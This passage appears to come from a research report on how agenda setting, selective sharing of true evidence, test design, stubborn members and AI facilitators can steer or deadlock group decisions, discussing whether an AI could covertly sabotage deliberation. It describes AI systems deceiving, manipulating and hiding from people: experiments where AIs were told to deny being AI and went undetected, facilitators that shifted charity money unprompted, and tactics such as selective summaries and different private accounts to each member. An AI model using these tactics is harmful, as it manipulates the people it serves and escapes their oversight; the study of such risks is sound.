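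A worse fallback gives the official more power. With a fallback of 40, the official can get spending of almost 60, and with a fallback of 0, almost 100. If the fallback is 50 or more, the official can't push spending above the fallback.

Romer and Rosenthal don't assume that voters' preferences are symmetric, so the median voter may not decide the result. In their example of three voters and a new bridge, the voter whose approval matters changes as the old bridge gets better. If the old bridge is bad enough, the voters approve a new one so expensive that all three would have preferred to spend less. The same reasoning made them suspicious of "zero-base" budgeting, which makes agencies justify their whole budget from nothing. If a legislature won't let a programme end, the agency running it can ask for a great deal.

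They assume that the official knows what voters want and faces no rival proposal, so an obvious defence is to let other people propose amendments. They also assume that the official can't change the fallback. That is less safe in an ordinary meeting, where anyone who can use up the afternoon can make it worse to end the day without a decision. By five o'clock, Dana's colleagues might have accepted a label they would have dismissed in the morning.

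### Voting on the reasons or on the conclusion

A group can also reach opposite verdicts from the same opinions, depending on which questions it votes on. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates this with a court of three judges. By law, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
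| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The defendant loses if the judges vote on the two premises and apply the law to the results, but wins if they vote directly on liability. None of the judges has reasoned badly. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma, and they prove that no general procedure that meets a few modest conditions, whether majority voting or another, can always turn consistent individual judgments into consistent group judgments.

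In another of their examples, three workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. The sacrifice is justified only if the danger is serious, the device would work, and the loss of pay is bearable. Two of the three workers accept each premise, but each worker rejects a different one, so all three oppose the sacrifice. Voting on each premise separately would commit them to it anyway.

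The blanket committee could split the same way as the judges. One member might believe that the control unit overheats under cover but doubt that many people cover it, a second might believe the reverse, and a third might accept both. Dana would want a single vote on "Is the blanket dangerous?", which she would win because two of the three would say no. Somebody who wanted to stop the launch would ask for separate votes on the two facts, because each would pass by two to one.

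Both procedures are respectable, so a critic can learn more about manipulation from when the procedure was chosen than from its quality. The choice is more suspicious if somebody made it after learning how the members would vote. A group can protect itself with fairly little effort by settling the procedure before anyone has that information.

The order of decisions also matters when a group has to stay consistent over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. In September it must decide whether to cut spending elsewhere, and its earlier votes push it to do so even if most members are opposed. If the party had rejected those cuts first, it would have found it harder to promise both lower taxes and higher defence spending.

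An agenda setter may not need to change the order of the questions. Dietrich (2013), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, shows that changing which propositions a group considers can sometimes reverse its judgment on one of them. He identifies two properties as central to preventing this: judging each proposition separately, and respecting any consensus among the members, including an unspoken one. He proves that a voting rule can almost never have both.

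### Adding a dimension to the dispute

The political scientist William Riker argued that people who are losing a dispute can win it by adding a new dimension that splits the majority opposing them. He called this kind of manoeuvre "heresthetic".

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal must decide by majority vote how many thousands to spend on safety testing. Ann wants 20, Ben 50 and Cal 80. On that question alone, 50 beats every other figure. Ann then raises a new issue, the warranty, which is currently zero. Ben wants 60 months, while Ann and Cal want none, and all three care as much about a month of warranty as about a thousand in spending. Ann proposes spending 40 with a 20-month warranty. This package is slightly closer to her ideal than 50 with no warranty, and much closer to Ben's, so they both vote for it and it passes two to one.

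Cal can then propose spending 60 with a 30-month warranty, which he and Ben both prefer to Ann's package. Ann can look for another offer in turn, and so on. There is always another package that some majority honestly prefers, so someone who only wanted to prolong the dispute could keep proposing new ones. Ali and colleagues find that their chair may similarly gain by linking a simple decision to other issues, even ones where the status quo is already what she wants.

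Good deliberation seems to have the opposite effect. List and colleagues studied nine Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of the public spends a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning experts. They examined whether people came to see the options as lying along a single line. With electricity, for example, people might place coal at one end as cheap and dirty, wind at the other as clean and expensive, and gas somewhere between. Preferences are "single-peaked" if each person has a favourite point on a shared line and likes other options less the farther they are from it. When everyone's preferences fit the same line, there are no cycles, and the median person's favourite beats every other option.

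Across the thirteen issues, the share of participants whose rankings fit the best available line rose by an average of ten percentage points. The largest rise, from 52% to 80%, came when people around New Haven, Connecticut, discussed how towns should share property-tax revenue. The share rose by about fifteen points among participants who knew more by the end and by about five among the rest. People agreed more on what the dispute was about, although their first choices became slightly more varied on average.

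The gain disappeared on the three most prominent issues, which were the British monarchy, an Australian republic and New Haven's airport. List and colleagues suggest that people had already thought these issues over. Riker had said that discussion might create a shared dimension, but he expected this only for "issues of minor importance".

The moderators in these polls were trained to stay neutral. A participant or facilitator who kept introducing new considerations could plausibly undo the gain, though List and colleagues did not test this. A group that kept its shared line could still be manipulated with the take-it-or-leave-it offer, which works even when preferences are single-peaked.

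One remedy is to make the group settle one thing at a time, as Shepsle (1979) proposed in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*. If Ann, Ben and Cal have to vote on spending and the warranty separately, they settle on 50 and no warranty, and neither Ann nor Cal can upset the result with a package. Legislatures do something similar when they assign each subject to its own committee. Fixed rules like these bring stability, but they also give power to whoever decides which matters belong together. They can also keep out relevant concerns. In a meeting about label wording, a strict chair could rule the engineer out of order for mentioning overheating, because it adds a dimension to the discussion.

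### What an AI would still have to obtain

Rosenthal (2012) writes in *The Setter Model* that predicting what an agenda setter can achieve requires specifying what the setter wants, what the voters want, the rules, how the voters behave and who knows what. An AI system might have its aim from the start, but it would have to find out most of the rest.

The theorems mostly assume that the setter knows the voters' preferences, whereas the FBI had to recruit informants to get anything like that knowledge. A facilitator could ask members to rank the options, which is a normal part of the job. An ordinary participant would have to infer the rankings from what people said, and people often keep their second choices to themselves. A setter who misjudges how members will vote can lose. In the three-voter cycle, a chair who wants x and wrongly assumes that members will vote honestly gets z, because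 her colleagues see through her plan and together vote to defeat it. The theorems also treat preferences as fixed, but people's preferences shift as they talk, so an AI would have to keep updating its estimates.

Participants and facilitators differ even more in their control over procedure. A participant can only suggest an order of business, and the others can refuse. A facilitator may get to choose the order, the wording and when to close the discussion, although the facilitator has much less power if the group can amend the agenda or call its own votes. Many groups never hold a formal vote and instead talk until somebody sums up and nobody objects. The theorems don't apply to these groups, but the person or system writing the summary still has some of the chair's power. Experiments are needed to find out how far AI facilitators can steer a group.

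## How true information can mislead or divide a group

A participant who can't set the agenda can still choose which true facts to pass on, which tests to ask for and which members to encourage. Philosophers, economists and network scientists have modelled how these choices affect a group, sometimes assuming that its members reason perfectly. As with the voting theorems, the results are exact but depend on assumptions that a real committee may not meet.

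### Sharing only the studies that came out wrong

In 1954 the American tobacco industry sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised research favourable to cigarettes. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) call this tactic selective sharing when the industry promotes independent scientists' research rather than producing its own. They built a computer model to test whether the tactic could mislead people who update their beliefs correctly.

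In the model, scientists choose between an old treatment, A, and a new one, B. Everyone knows that A works half the time. B works slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists know only that its rate is either 55% or 45%. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief in B. In every round, those who favour B try it a fixed number of times, while those who favour A use A and learn nothing new from it. All the scientists share their results with their neighbours in a network and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. A run ends when they have all settled on A or are all more than 99% sure of B.

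Weatherall and colleagues then add policy makers, who do no research, listen to some of the scientists and start out doubting B. They also add a propagandist, who sees every result and, in each round, sends the policy makers all the studies in which B succeeded less than half the time. He does not fabricate results or interfere with the scientists.

Someone who wants to mislead a group can share real studies that, by chance, make B look worse than it is. If B works 55% of the time, about 26% of ten-trial studies will show fewer than five successes. About 13% of hundred-trial studies will show fewer than fifty, and fewer than one in a thousand studies with a thousand trials will show fewer than five hundred.

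Suppose ten scientists each try B ten times and get 4, 3, 7, 6, 5, 6, 8, 4, 6 and 6 successes, for a total of 55 out of 100. An official starts 25% confident that B is better. By Bayes' rule, each success she hears about multiplies her odds on B by 11/9, and each failure multiplies them by 9/11. Her final belief depends on which of these genuine results reach her.

| What the official hears | Her belief that B is better |
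|---|---|
| All ten studies | 71% |
| All ten, then the three bad ones again from the propagandist | 33% |
| Two studies with six successes each, plus the three bad ones | 13% |
| Only the three bad ones | 6% |
| Only the three bad ones, but she knows that ten studies exist and that he sends every bad one | 52% |

In many of the simulations, the policy makers became nearly certain that A was better while the scientists correctly agreed on B. The policy makers were harder to mislead when they listened to more scientists or when B was much better than A. When the scientists ran large studies, the propagandist had almost no effect because he rarely had a misleading result to share. If the scientists could run only 100 trials in total, policy makers did better when two scientists ran 50 each than when ten ran 10 each.

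Adding scientists often made things worse. When the field grows from ten scientists to fifty, a policy maker who has time to hear from only five learns no more from them, but the propagandist can choose from about thirteen misleading ten-trial studies per round instead of two or three.

The propagandist can also run his own studies and publish only the ones he likes, which works best when each study is as small as possible. If he has the money for a thousand trials, he could run a thousand one-trial studies and publish the 450 or so in which B fails. A single large study would almost certainly favour B, leaving him nothing to publish. In this version, more independent scientists always help the policy makers, because he no longer uses their results. Weatherall and colleagues consider selective sharing the better strategy in many cases, since it costs less, carries less risk and is harder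 to detect.

They also replaced the propagandist with a well-meaning journalist who reports one result for each side in every round. The policy makers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than if the journalist had picked two results at random. Most people would call an AI facilitator balanced if it summarised one study for and one against, but it would have the same effect.

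The policy makers in the model make two mistakes that a careful person could avoid. They count a study twice if they hear about it twice, as in the second row of the table. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist became weaker but the overall pattern remained. The policy makers also treat the propagandist's selection of studies as a fair sample. The official in the last row knows how he selects them, so she infers that the other seven studies did not go against B. The same three reports therefore raise her confidence instead of lowering it.

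She can make that correction only if she knows how many studies exist and that somebody is filtering them. Discounting can also go wrong. Weatherall and colleagues cite earlier modelling in which reasonable-looking rules for handling unreliable sources split a community into permanently opposed camps.

An AI system that searches the literature for a committee would be in the propagandist's position, because it sees every study and reports to every member. If the members read nothing else, the fourth row of the table describes their situation.

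### Choosing the test

Someone who fully accounts for a partisan's bias can still do badly if the partisan decides what to investigate. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a judge and a prosecutor who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge thinks convicting an innocent person is as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but he must by law report the full results.

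Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation and convicts only the 30 guilty defendants if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of those 60 defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all.

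The prosecutor reports every result honestly, and the judge knows that he designed the investigation to get convictions. Her verdicts are still the best she can reach with the evidence she has, but the evidence doesn't make her right more often. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have been right about 70 defendants. Now she is right about the 40 she acquits and 30 of the 60 she convicts, which is also 70.

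Weatherall and colleagues describe a real case of choosing the test, involving drugs meant to prevent heart failure. Studies that measured irregular heartbeats found the drugs very successful, but later studies that counted deaths found that they killed patients. The industry had funded the studies that measured heartbeats. Dana could do something similar by asking for a test of the control unit on an open table.

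The prosecutor's plan is fragile because he has to know what the judge already believes. If only 25% of defendants are guilty and he designs his investigation for 30%, it will point to guilt for 57 of every 100 defendants, but only 25 of those 57 will be guilty, so the judge will acquit everyone. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. The true rate of guilt could then be as low as 20%, if the convictions were barely justified, or almost as high as 70%, if the judge convicted only guilty people and nearly half the people she acquitted were guilty too.

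Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the prosecutor can't hide a result once he has it. In an ordinary meeting, a saboteur probably could, which gives him more freedom but also gives the others more reason to distrust him.

A rival can undo the prosecutor's advantage. If a defence lawyer could order her own tests, she would retest the 60 defendants whom the first investigation pointed to and clear 30 of them, bringing the conviction rate back to 30%. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) gives the general argument. If one side's gain is the other's loss and either side can reveal everything, each can secure at least what it would get from full disclosure, so neither can get more.

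Competition doesn't always work this well. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, find that adding rival senders has no predictable effect in general, and describe a condition under which it does no harm. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) cites a more recent result that full disclosure can arise when the senders want opposite things. Wu and Ye ran a laboratory experiment, reported in a paper also called *Competition in Persuasion*. They found that a single sender used a noisy test and the receiver went along with it, much as Kamenica and Gentzkow predicted. Two competing senders revealed more in total.

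A group therefore gets this protection only if someone present wants the opposite outcome and can run a test. The electric blanket's future customers had the strongest interest in a second test, but none of them was present.

### Eleven votes and three opinions

A group may also do badly because its members stop judging for themselves. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters judge independently and each is more likely right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If eleven members are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 75% of the time.

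Now suppose the eleven members form camps of four, four and three, and everyone in a camp copies one person. Any two camps can outvote the third, so the result depends on only three judgments. The majority is then right only about 65% of the time, although each member is still right 60% of the time. A saboteur could cause this by making sure people hear a respected colleague's opinion before forming their own.

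Statisticians estimate how many independent votes a group is worth by dividing the number of members, n, by 1 + (n − 1)c, where c is the average correlation between two members' votes. For the three camps, c is about 0.27, so the group is worth roughly three independent votes. At that correlation, it can never be worth more than about 3.7, however many people join.

This number is only a rough guide to accuracy, because two groups with the same average correlation can perform differently (*The Phases of Hierarchy*, 2026). If all eleven members copy a single source 27% of the time and otherwise judge independently, the correlation is the same as before, but the majority is right about 71% of the time.

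A group that consults several AI models may have fewer independent opinions than it thinks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Its majority was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. The best single model did almost as well as the whole panel. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time. Kohli found similar dependence between models on three other sets of questions. The panel included GPT-4o and other models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may differ.

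Members' votes can be correlated even if the members never meet. A secret ballot keeps them from copying each other, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, they may all have relied on the same witness or read the same report. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows that shared evidence, such as an innocent person's hair blown to a crime scene by the wind, can mislead a thousand jurors as easily as one. As a jury grows, its chance of being right approaches the chance that its shared evidence isn't misleading. If that chance is 80%, adding jurors moves the jury's reliability towards 80% rather than 100%.

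A saboteur who chooses the shared evidence can therefore mislead everyone at once. If a biased selection of studies lowers each member's chance of being right from 60% to 40%, a majority of eleven will be right only about 25% of the time, and a larger group will do worse.

However, keeping people apart is the wrong way to protect their independence. Condorcet's theorem assumes that each member can judge the question alone, and nobody on the blanket committee could do that without hearing what the others knew. A group can still keep some independence if members write down their opinions, along with what they alone know, before they start talking.

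### Members who never change their minds

*Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2010) models people who influence each other through conversation. Each person's opinion is a number. When an ordinary member talks to a neighbour in the network, her opinion moves part of the way towards the neighbour's. A few stubborn members never change their opinions.

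If there are no stubborn members and everyone is connected, the group eventually agrees. If all the stubborn members share an opinion and can reach everyone, the group eventually adopts it. But if two stubborn members hold different opinions, the ordinary members they reach never settle on an opinion.

In the simplest case, one ordinary member talks to two stubborn ones, whose opinions are fixed at 0 and 1. Each time, she talks to one of them at random and moves her opinion halfway towards theirs. Starting from 0, she might go to 0.5, then 0.75, then back to 0.375. In the long run, her opinion is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If two ordinary members stand in a line between the stubborn ones, their opinions average one third and two thirds over time, but both keep moving.

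A saboteur can apparently cause a quarrel by supporting both sides, as Dana did with the two labels. A single stubborn advocate might win the argument, but two opposed advocates can keep everyone else moving back and forth between them without saying anything false.

This would probably end sooner in a real group than it does in the model. The model's ordinary members average opinions without asking for reasons, and they never notice that someone hasn't changed their mind in a hundred conversations. Real people often stop listening to such a person. They also have deadlines, and a committee can vote while its members still disagree. The model also doesn't represent which opinions are true, so it can't distinguish a juror who rightly holds out against a wrongful conviction from any other stubborn member. Researchers need experiments with human players to find out how much a few fixed votes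 matter when people can respond to them.

### Dividing people who face the same threat

The stubborn members in that model have no reason to want a quarrel. Park and Tegmark (2023) supply one in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, where they use a model of a conflict between two sides to explain why workers whose jobs AI is already replacing get so little help from workers whose jobs it may replace later.

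Each side splits its total strength equally among its parts. The sides fight a series of battles, one part against one part, and the odds in each battle equal the ratio of the two parts' strengths. A side with m parts loses the conflict once it has m more defeats than victories. If the threatened side has m parts and the enemy has n parts and s times the total strength, the threatened side's chance of winning is (1 − x^m) / (1 − x^(m+n)), where x is sm/n. If x is exactly 1, the chance is m/(m + n).

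If a side faces an undivided enemy twice as strong, it wins 33% of the time when united, 24% when split in two, and 17% when split in three. The enemy therefore gains by dividing its opponent, even without becoming stronger.

A divided side sometimes does better than a united one, though. If the enemy has only a quarter of the threatened side's strength, that side wins 80% of the time if united and 86% if split in two, because the second part gives it another chance after a defeat. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best once the enemy is strong enough.

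They then ask when people would agree to unite. Uniting requires each member to give something up now, and any member can veto it. In the example with an enemy twice as strong, merging two parts into one raises the chance of winning by 9.5 percentage points. A member who values victory at 100 should be willing to give up as much as 9.5, but she might refuse to give up even 5 if she cares little about the future, underestimates what defeat would do to her, or expects to gain from the enemy's victory. She may also misjudge the enemy's strength. If she thinks it is twenty times as strong as her own side, unity seems to add only 2.3 points, which is too little to justify giving up 5. If she thinks it is a quarter as strong, she expects her side to do better divided.

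In this model, someone can keep a coalition from forming by changing just one member's estimate. True statements could do that, such as an accurate account of the enemy's last three victories. Real coalitions rarely need unanimous consent, so they should be harder to stop.

Park and Tegmark's clearest example of a mostly reasonable message dividing a group is Keep America Beautiful, an anti-littering organisation that the packaging industry and its associates created. Its advertisements told people that they started pollution and could stop it. Park and Tegmark argue that this divided environmentalists who wanted to clean up litter from those who thought doing so distracted from the amount of packaging that companies produced. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose sound research showed that asbestos causes lung cancer, because his work drew attention away from cigarettes.

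These examples fit the model, but Park and Tegmark chose them as illustrations and call the support they give preliminary. They don't compare divided movements with similar united ones, and some of their other cases are military campaigns, where the analogy with deliberation is loose. Two regiments are stronger together, but two groups of environmentalists might disagree because one of them is wrong. The model assumes that the members' interests coincide and that they can only fail to notice this.

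### When disagreement helps

For Park and Tegmark, division mainly weakens a side, but a group trying to learn something can benefit from some division. Weatherall and colleagues build on work by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, who found that networks of scientists with fewer connections often reached the truth more reliably. If everyone hears every result at once, a run of bad luck with B can persuade the whole community to switch to A. Nobody then tests B again, so nobody discovers the mistake. In a sparser network, some scientists miss the bad news and keep testing B. Later modelling found that this benefit appears only when the problem is hard, for instance because the two options are nearly equal or the studies are small.

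This kind of disagreement helps because it keeps people testing both options, and it ends when the evidence becomes clear. A dispute between members who ignore all evidence does neither. The two may look alike to people in the meeting for some time, so a rule that pushed every group towards quick agreement would remove good disagreement along with the manufactured kind.

Slow agreement also has a drawback when a propagandist is at work, because he can keep sharing misleading results until the scientists agree. Weatherall and colleagues compared scientists who all shared results with each other and scientists who each shared with only two neighbours and so agreed more slowly. When B succeeded 55% of the time and each study had five trials, the policy makers did better if the scientists were fully connected. When B succeeded 70% of the time and each study had twenty trials, the propagandist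 had few misleading results to share, and the slower network gave the policy makers more time to learn the truth.

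## Experiments with AI systems inside human groups

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, two stubborn members with opposing views can keep a group from ever settling. In 2019, before chatbots could keep up with a group conversation, Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues tested something similar on 2,520 people (*Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions*).

### Accurate polls and stubborn bots

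The players formed two teams of twelve, yellow and purple, and had four minutes to settle a vote. They could keep changing their intended vote while watching a poll of other players. A team won if it ended with more than 60% of the vote, and its members earned four times as much as the losers. If neither team passed 60%, nobody earned a bonus. Players therefore had an incentive to win, but also to accept a loss rather than a deadlock.

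Each poll accurately reported the intentions of the players in it, and the experimenters changed only whose intentions each player saw. They called the result information gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing voting districts to favour a party.

Suppose each poll covers six players, each player appears in six polls, and everyone starts out loyal to their own team. The two teams then have equal influence. The experimenter can still show 18 of the 24 players a poll with four yellow votes and two purple ones, if the other six players, all purple, see only purple votes. Yellow then appears to be winning in the polls shown to three quarters of the players, including half the purple team, because much of purple's influence falls on players who already agree with it.

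With an imbalance of this size, the favoured team got 57% of the vote on average. According to the MIT News article *How “information gerrymandering” influences voters*, about half the players whose poll showed the other team on course to win voted for that team.

In other games, the experimenters replaced some players with bots that always signalled a vote for the same team.

| What players saw | Favoured team's average vote | Games in which either team won |
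|---|---|---|
| Balanced polls | No favoured team | 55% |
| Polls arranged to favour one team | 57% | 45% |
| Bots on one side | 53% | 18% |
| Polls in which both teams saw mostly their own side | No favoured team | 15% |
| Bots on both sides | No favoured team | 0% |

The bots were much better at causing deadlock than at winning. Putting six bots on one side raised that side's vote by a few points, but that side did not win significantly more often than its opponents. With bots on both sides, every game ended in deadlock. Dana's support for both labels works the same way, and in these games the tactic worked even though deadlock was losing people money.

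Part of the effect is arithmetic, because a team needed 15 of the 24 votes and no one could get a bot to change its vote. The players also couldn't talk, whereas in a real meeting someone could ask the stubborn member for a reason or propose a new voting rule. Each condition had at most a few dozen games, so the percentages are rough.

The accurate polls are more relevant to an AI than the bots are. An AI note-taker that tells each member where "the others" stand can choose whose views to include, as the experimenters did, and all its reports could still be true. It might also cause an imbalance by accident. Stewart and colleagues found similar imbalances, which may be unplanned, among legislators who sponsor bills together and in online political discussion.

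### The hidden-profile task

Psychologists use the hidden-profile task to study groups that, unlike the players in the voting game, have something to find out. Members can find the right answer only by pooling facts that each holds alone. The blanket committee faced a hidden profile, since the engineer knew about the overheating and a colleague knew about the pillows.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) asked groups of five to choose one of three invented cities to host a sporting event. Each city had ten facts, scored +1 if good, −1 if bad and 0 if neutral. Each member was identified by a colour and saw only some of the facts.

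| Whose facts | Eldoron | Myloria | Cragnio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole group's | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Blue's | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Orange's | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Green's, Pink's or Red's | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Eldoron is clearly the best city, but all five members arrive preferring Myloria. If they begin by comparing favourites, they will find that they agree and may see no reason to go on. Groups also tend to discuss facts that everybody already knows, and members tend to mention facts that support their first choice. A group can therefore fail at this task even when everyone is honest and nobody wants it to fail.

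Alsobay and colleagues randomly assigned 281 groups to work without help, to read a one-time message encouraging everyone to share, or to have a human or AI facilitator. The AI, GPT-4o, had none of the task's 30 facts. It sent a message every 90 seconds and often asked a silent member by name to contribute. Groups with the AI brought up about three more facts than groups without help. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with the AI, compared with 39% of the groups without help.

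The extra facts didn't help. Groups with the AI chose Eldoron 23% of the time, compared with 31% for groups working alone, a difference that could easily be chance. Groups with human facilitators chose it 30% of the time. If the groups had added up the facts they mentioned, 63% of those with the AI would have chosen Eldoron. At least 40% of the groups with the AI therefore had enough information in the chat to choose correctly but didn't.

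A saboteur might not need to keep two facts apart, as Dana did. In Alsobay and colleagues' statistical analysis, a group's choice between Myloria and Eldoron was nearly twice as strongly associated with what members said about Myloria as with what they said about Eldoron. People can hear the decisive fact and give it too little weight because they already have a favourite.

### When an AI facilitator helped

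Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) got a much better result in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each candidate had ten ratings. All three members saw four of them, and each member saw two more that the others did not. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings.

After each new message, GPT-5 scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for an alternative. If the highest score passed a threshold, it wrote that kind of message. In some groups everyone saw the same messages from GPT-5, and in others each member had a private facilitator. GPT-5 was not given the candidates' ratings or told which candidate was best.

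Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) unanimously chose the right candidate. The figure was 26 of 46 (56.5%) both with a shared facilitator and with private facilitators.

Several differences could explain why this facilitator helped and the one in the cities task did not, though nobody has tested them separately. In the cities task, all five members were given the same wrong favourite, whereas in the hiring task each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the group had a disagreement to resolve. Participants in the hiring task also knew the scoring rule and could earn a bonus, while those choosing a city had to judge how much humid weather mattered. GPT-5 is also a newer model than GPT-4o, and it could challenge an early consensus instead of just collecting facts.

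Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, so a two-to-one vote for that candidate counted as a failure. Groups with a facilitator had more than four times the odds of reaching a unanimous vote, right or wrong, so they may have improved partly by agreeing more often. Consistent with this, groups with private facilitators did not reveal significantly more private facts about the best candidate than groups working alone.

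Even so, this is the best evidence that an AI can change a group's decision without supplying any facts about the options. The AI chose when to sum up, whom to prompt and when to raise an alternative, and the rate of correct decisions rose by 24 percentage points. An AI that made the same choices with the opposite aim could presumably do harm, but the size of the benefit doesn't show how large that harm would be. Two thirds of the groups failed to reach the correct decision without help, so a saboteur could have changed the outcome from right to wrong only in the remaining third.

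Private facilitators also pose a risk, because an AI that talks to each member separately could give each one a different, accurate summary, and the members would have to compare notes to find out. One participant complained that the AI "had different responses for every group member".

### How facilitators moved money without being told to

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) gave groups a decision with consequences outside the experiment. In two studies with 879 people, groups of three discussed how to divide a budget among three charities. Each discussion lasted five minutes. The groups' answers determined how $7,200 was divided among nine charities in all, and groups that agreed more closely had more influence on the payout.

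In the larger study, each of 225 groups worked once without a facilitator and once with each of two kinds of AI facilitator. One kind mainly summarised the discussion. The other stepped in when it detected a common fault in conversation, such as agreeing too early or giving no reasons.

Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, perhaps because the median group already scored about 91 out of 100 for agreement after the first round of discussion. But the facilitators did shift some of the money between charities. The Global Fund for Women's share of the budget was 5.5 percentage points lower with the fault-finding facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one.

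Nobody had told the AI to favour or oppose any charity. Parisi and colleagues suggest, based on the transcripts, that both facilitators tended to repeat the splits that participants proposed, which gave unusual proposals more weight. Suppose two members want to give a charity 40% and the third wants to give it 10%. A facilitator who says "Proposals so far range from 10% to 40%" is accurate, but gives one person's figure the same prominence as the figure two people chose. Weatherall and colleagues' well-meaning journalist made the same mistake by reporting one study for each side.

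Parisi and colleagues treat the steering result as exploratory because they designed the study to measure agreement, not outcomes for particular charities. They inferred the explanation from transcripts and did not test it, for example by preventing a facilitator from repeating numbers. The shift is small compared with what a determined chair could attempt, but an AI that can move money by accident could probably move more on purpose, particularly if it had a particular proposal to promote by repetition.

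The participants liked having a facilitator, so a company that judged one by its users' ratings would have missed the steering. Many said it had made sure that everyone was heard, yet messages were spread just as unevenly among the members as before, and the three people together wrote about one message fewer. In the smaller study, which compared models, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote more than four times as many words as the three humans combined, and participants preferred it to a model that wrote far less.

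### An unpleasant teammate and a worse decision

An AI can also join a group as an ordinary member, without a facilitator's recognised role. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) placed AI participants in three-member text chats with people who did not know that an AI might be present. The experiment involved 905 people in 572 groups. Some groups were entirely human, while others had one or two AI members with either a supportive or a contrarian manner. The contrarian AI questioned suggestions, dismissed some of them and tried to interrupt any emerging agreement.

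Each group spent ten minutes on one of three tasks: ranking objects by their usefulness after a plane crash in a frozen forest, deciding whom a self-driving car should save, or inventing a film plot. Members did the task alone before the discussion and again afterwards.

Groups of two people and one contrarian AI scored 0.67 standard deviations lower than all-human groups on psychological safety, meaning how safe members feel admitting mistakes and raising difficult points. A typical person in these groups felt less safe than roughly three quarters of the people in all-human groups. Two raters who did not know which groups contained an AI scored the quality of these groups' discussions 0.86 standard deviations lower than that of all-human groups.

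On the survival task, however, people who had worked with one contrarian AI improved more than people in all-human groups, by 0.88 standard deviations. Their rankings moved closer to those of experts. On the other two tasks, the contrarian AI did not significantly affect how much people improved.

So a discussion can feel worse, and look worse to outsiders, while its members learn more from it. The scoring scheme helps explain the contrast. Raters gave marks for sharing ideas, engaging with each other and making progress towards a conclusion, and a member who keeps interrupting agreement will lower at least the last of these. Someone who used such ratings to look for sabotage would have flagged the AI that helped most and passed a pleasant AI that led everybody smoothly to the wrong answer.

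The disagreement itself may not have helped. In a follow-up comparison, people who worked with two supportive AIs also improved more than people in all-human groups. The AIs may simply have contributed useful information about surviving in the cold. The improvement was measured when people redid the task alone, and the experiment did not score a joint decision. An AI that stopped a group from ever agreeing would score no lower on this measure, but it would keep a committee from meeting its deadline.

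### Whether people can spot the AI

At the end of the chat, participants said whether they thought each teammate was a human or an AI. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,572 of these judgments from 786 people. The two papers almost certainly describe the same experiment, because both report 905 participants, the same tasks, the same rules for when the AI spoke and an identical result from a 15-person pilot, although they exclude different numbers of people. The detection result is therefore a second finding from the same conversations and does not independently confirm the first.

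People labelled 32% of the AIs and 28% of the humans as AI. Their d′ ("d prime"), a measure of how well people tell two things apart, was 0.117, which is not reliably different from the zero expected from guessing. It would have been about 1 if they had identified 69% of the AIs and mistaken 31% of the humans for AIs. People who knew more about AI did no better.

The conversations contained enough clues for a statistical model to identify the AI in 95% of the groups it examined with two humans and one AI, where guessing would have been right a third of the time. The AIs used a wider vocabulary than the humans and fewer small grammatical words such as "the" and "of". Participants mostly relied on other signs, such as quick replies or a scripted feel, which had little to do with who was human.

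The participants had no reason to suspect an AI, and a warning might have made them more careful or only more suspicious of each other. The researchers also told the AIs to deny being AIs if asked, so a direct question would probably not have exposed them. The statistical model learned from other conversations with the same AIs, so it might do worse with an AI that wrote differently.

An AI may gain influence by hiding that it is an AI. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports an experiment in which people and AI agents had to converge on a description. People were less willing to adopt wording from a partner they believed was an AI, though this reluctance weakened when AIs made up a large share of the group.

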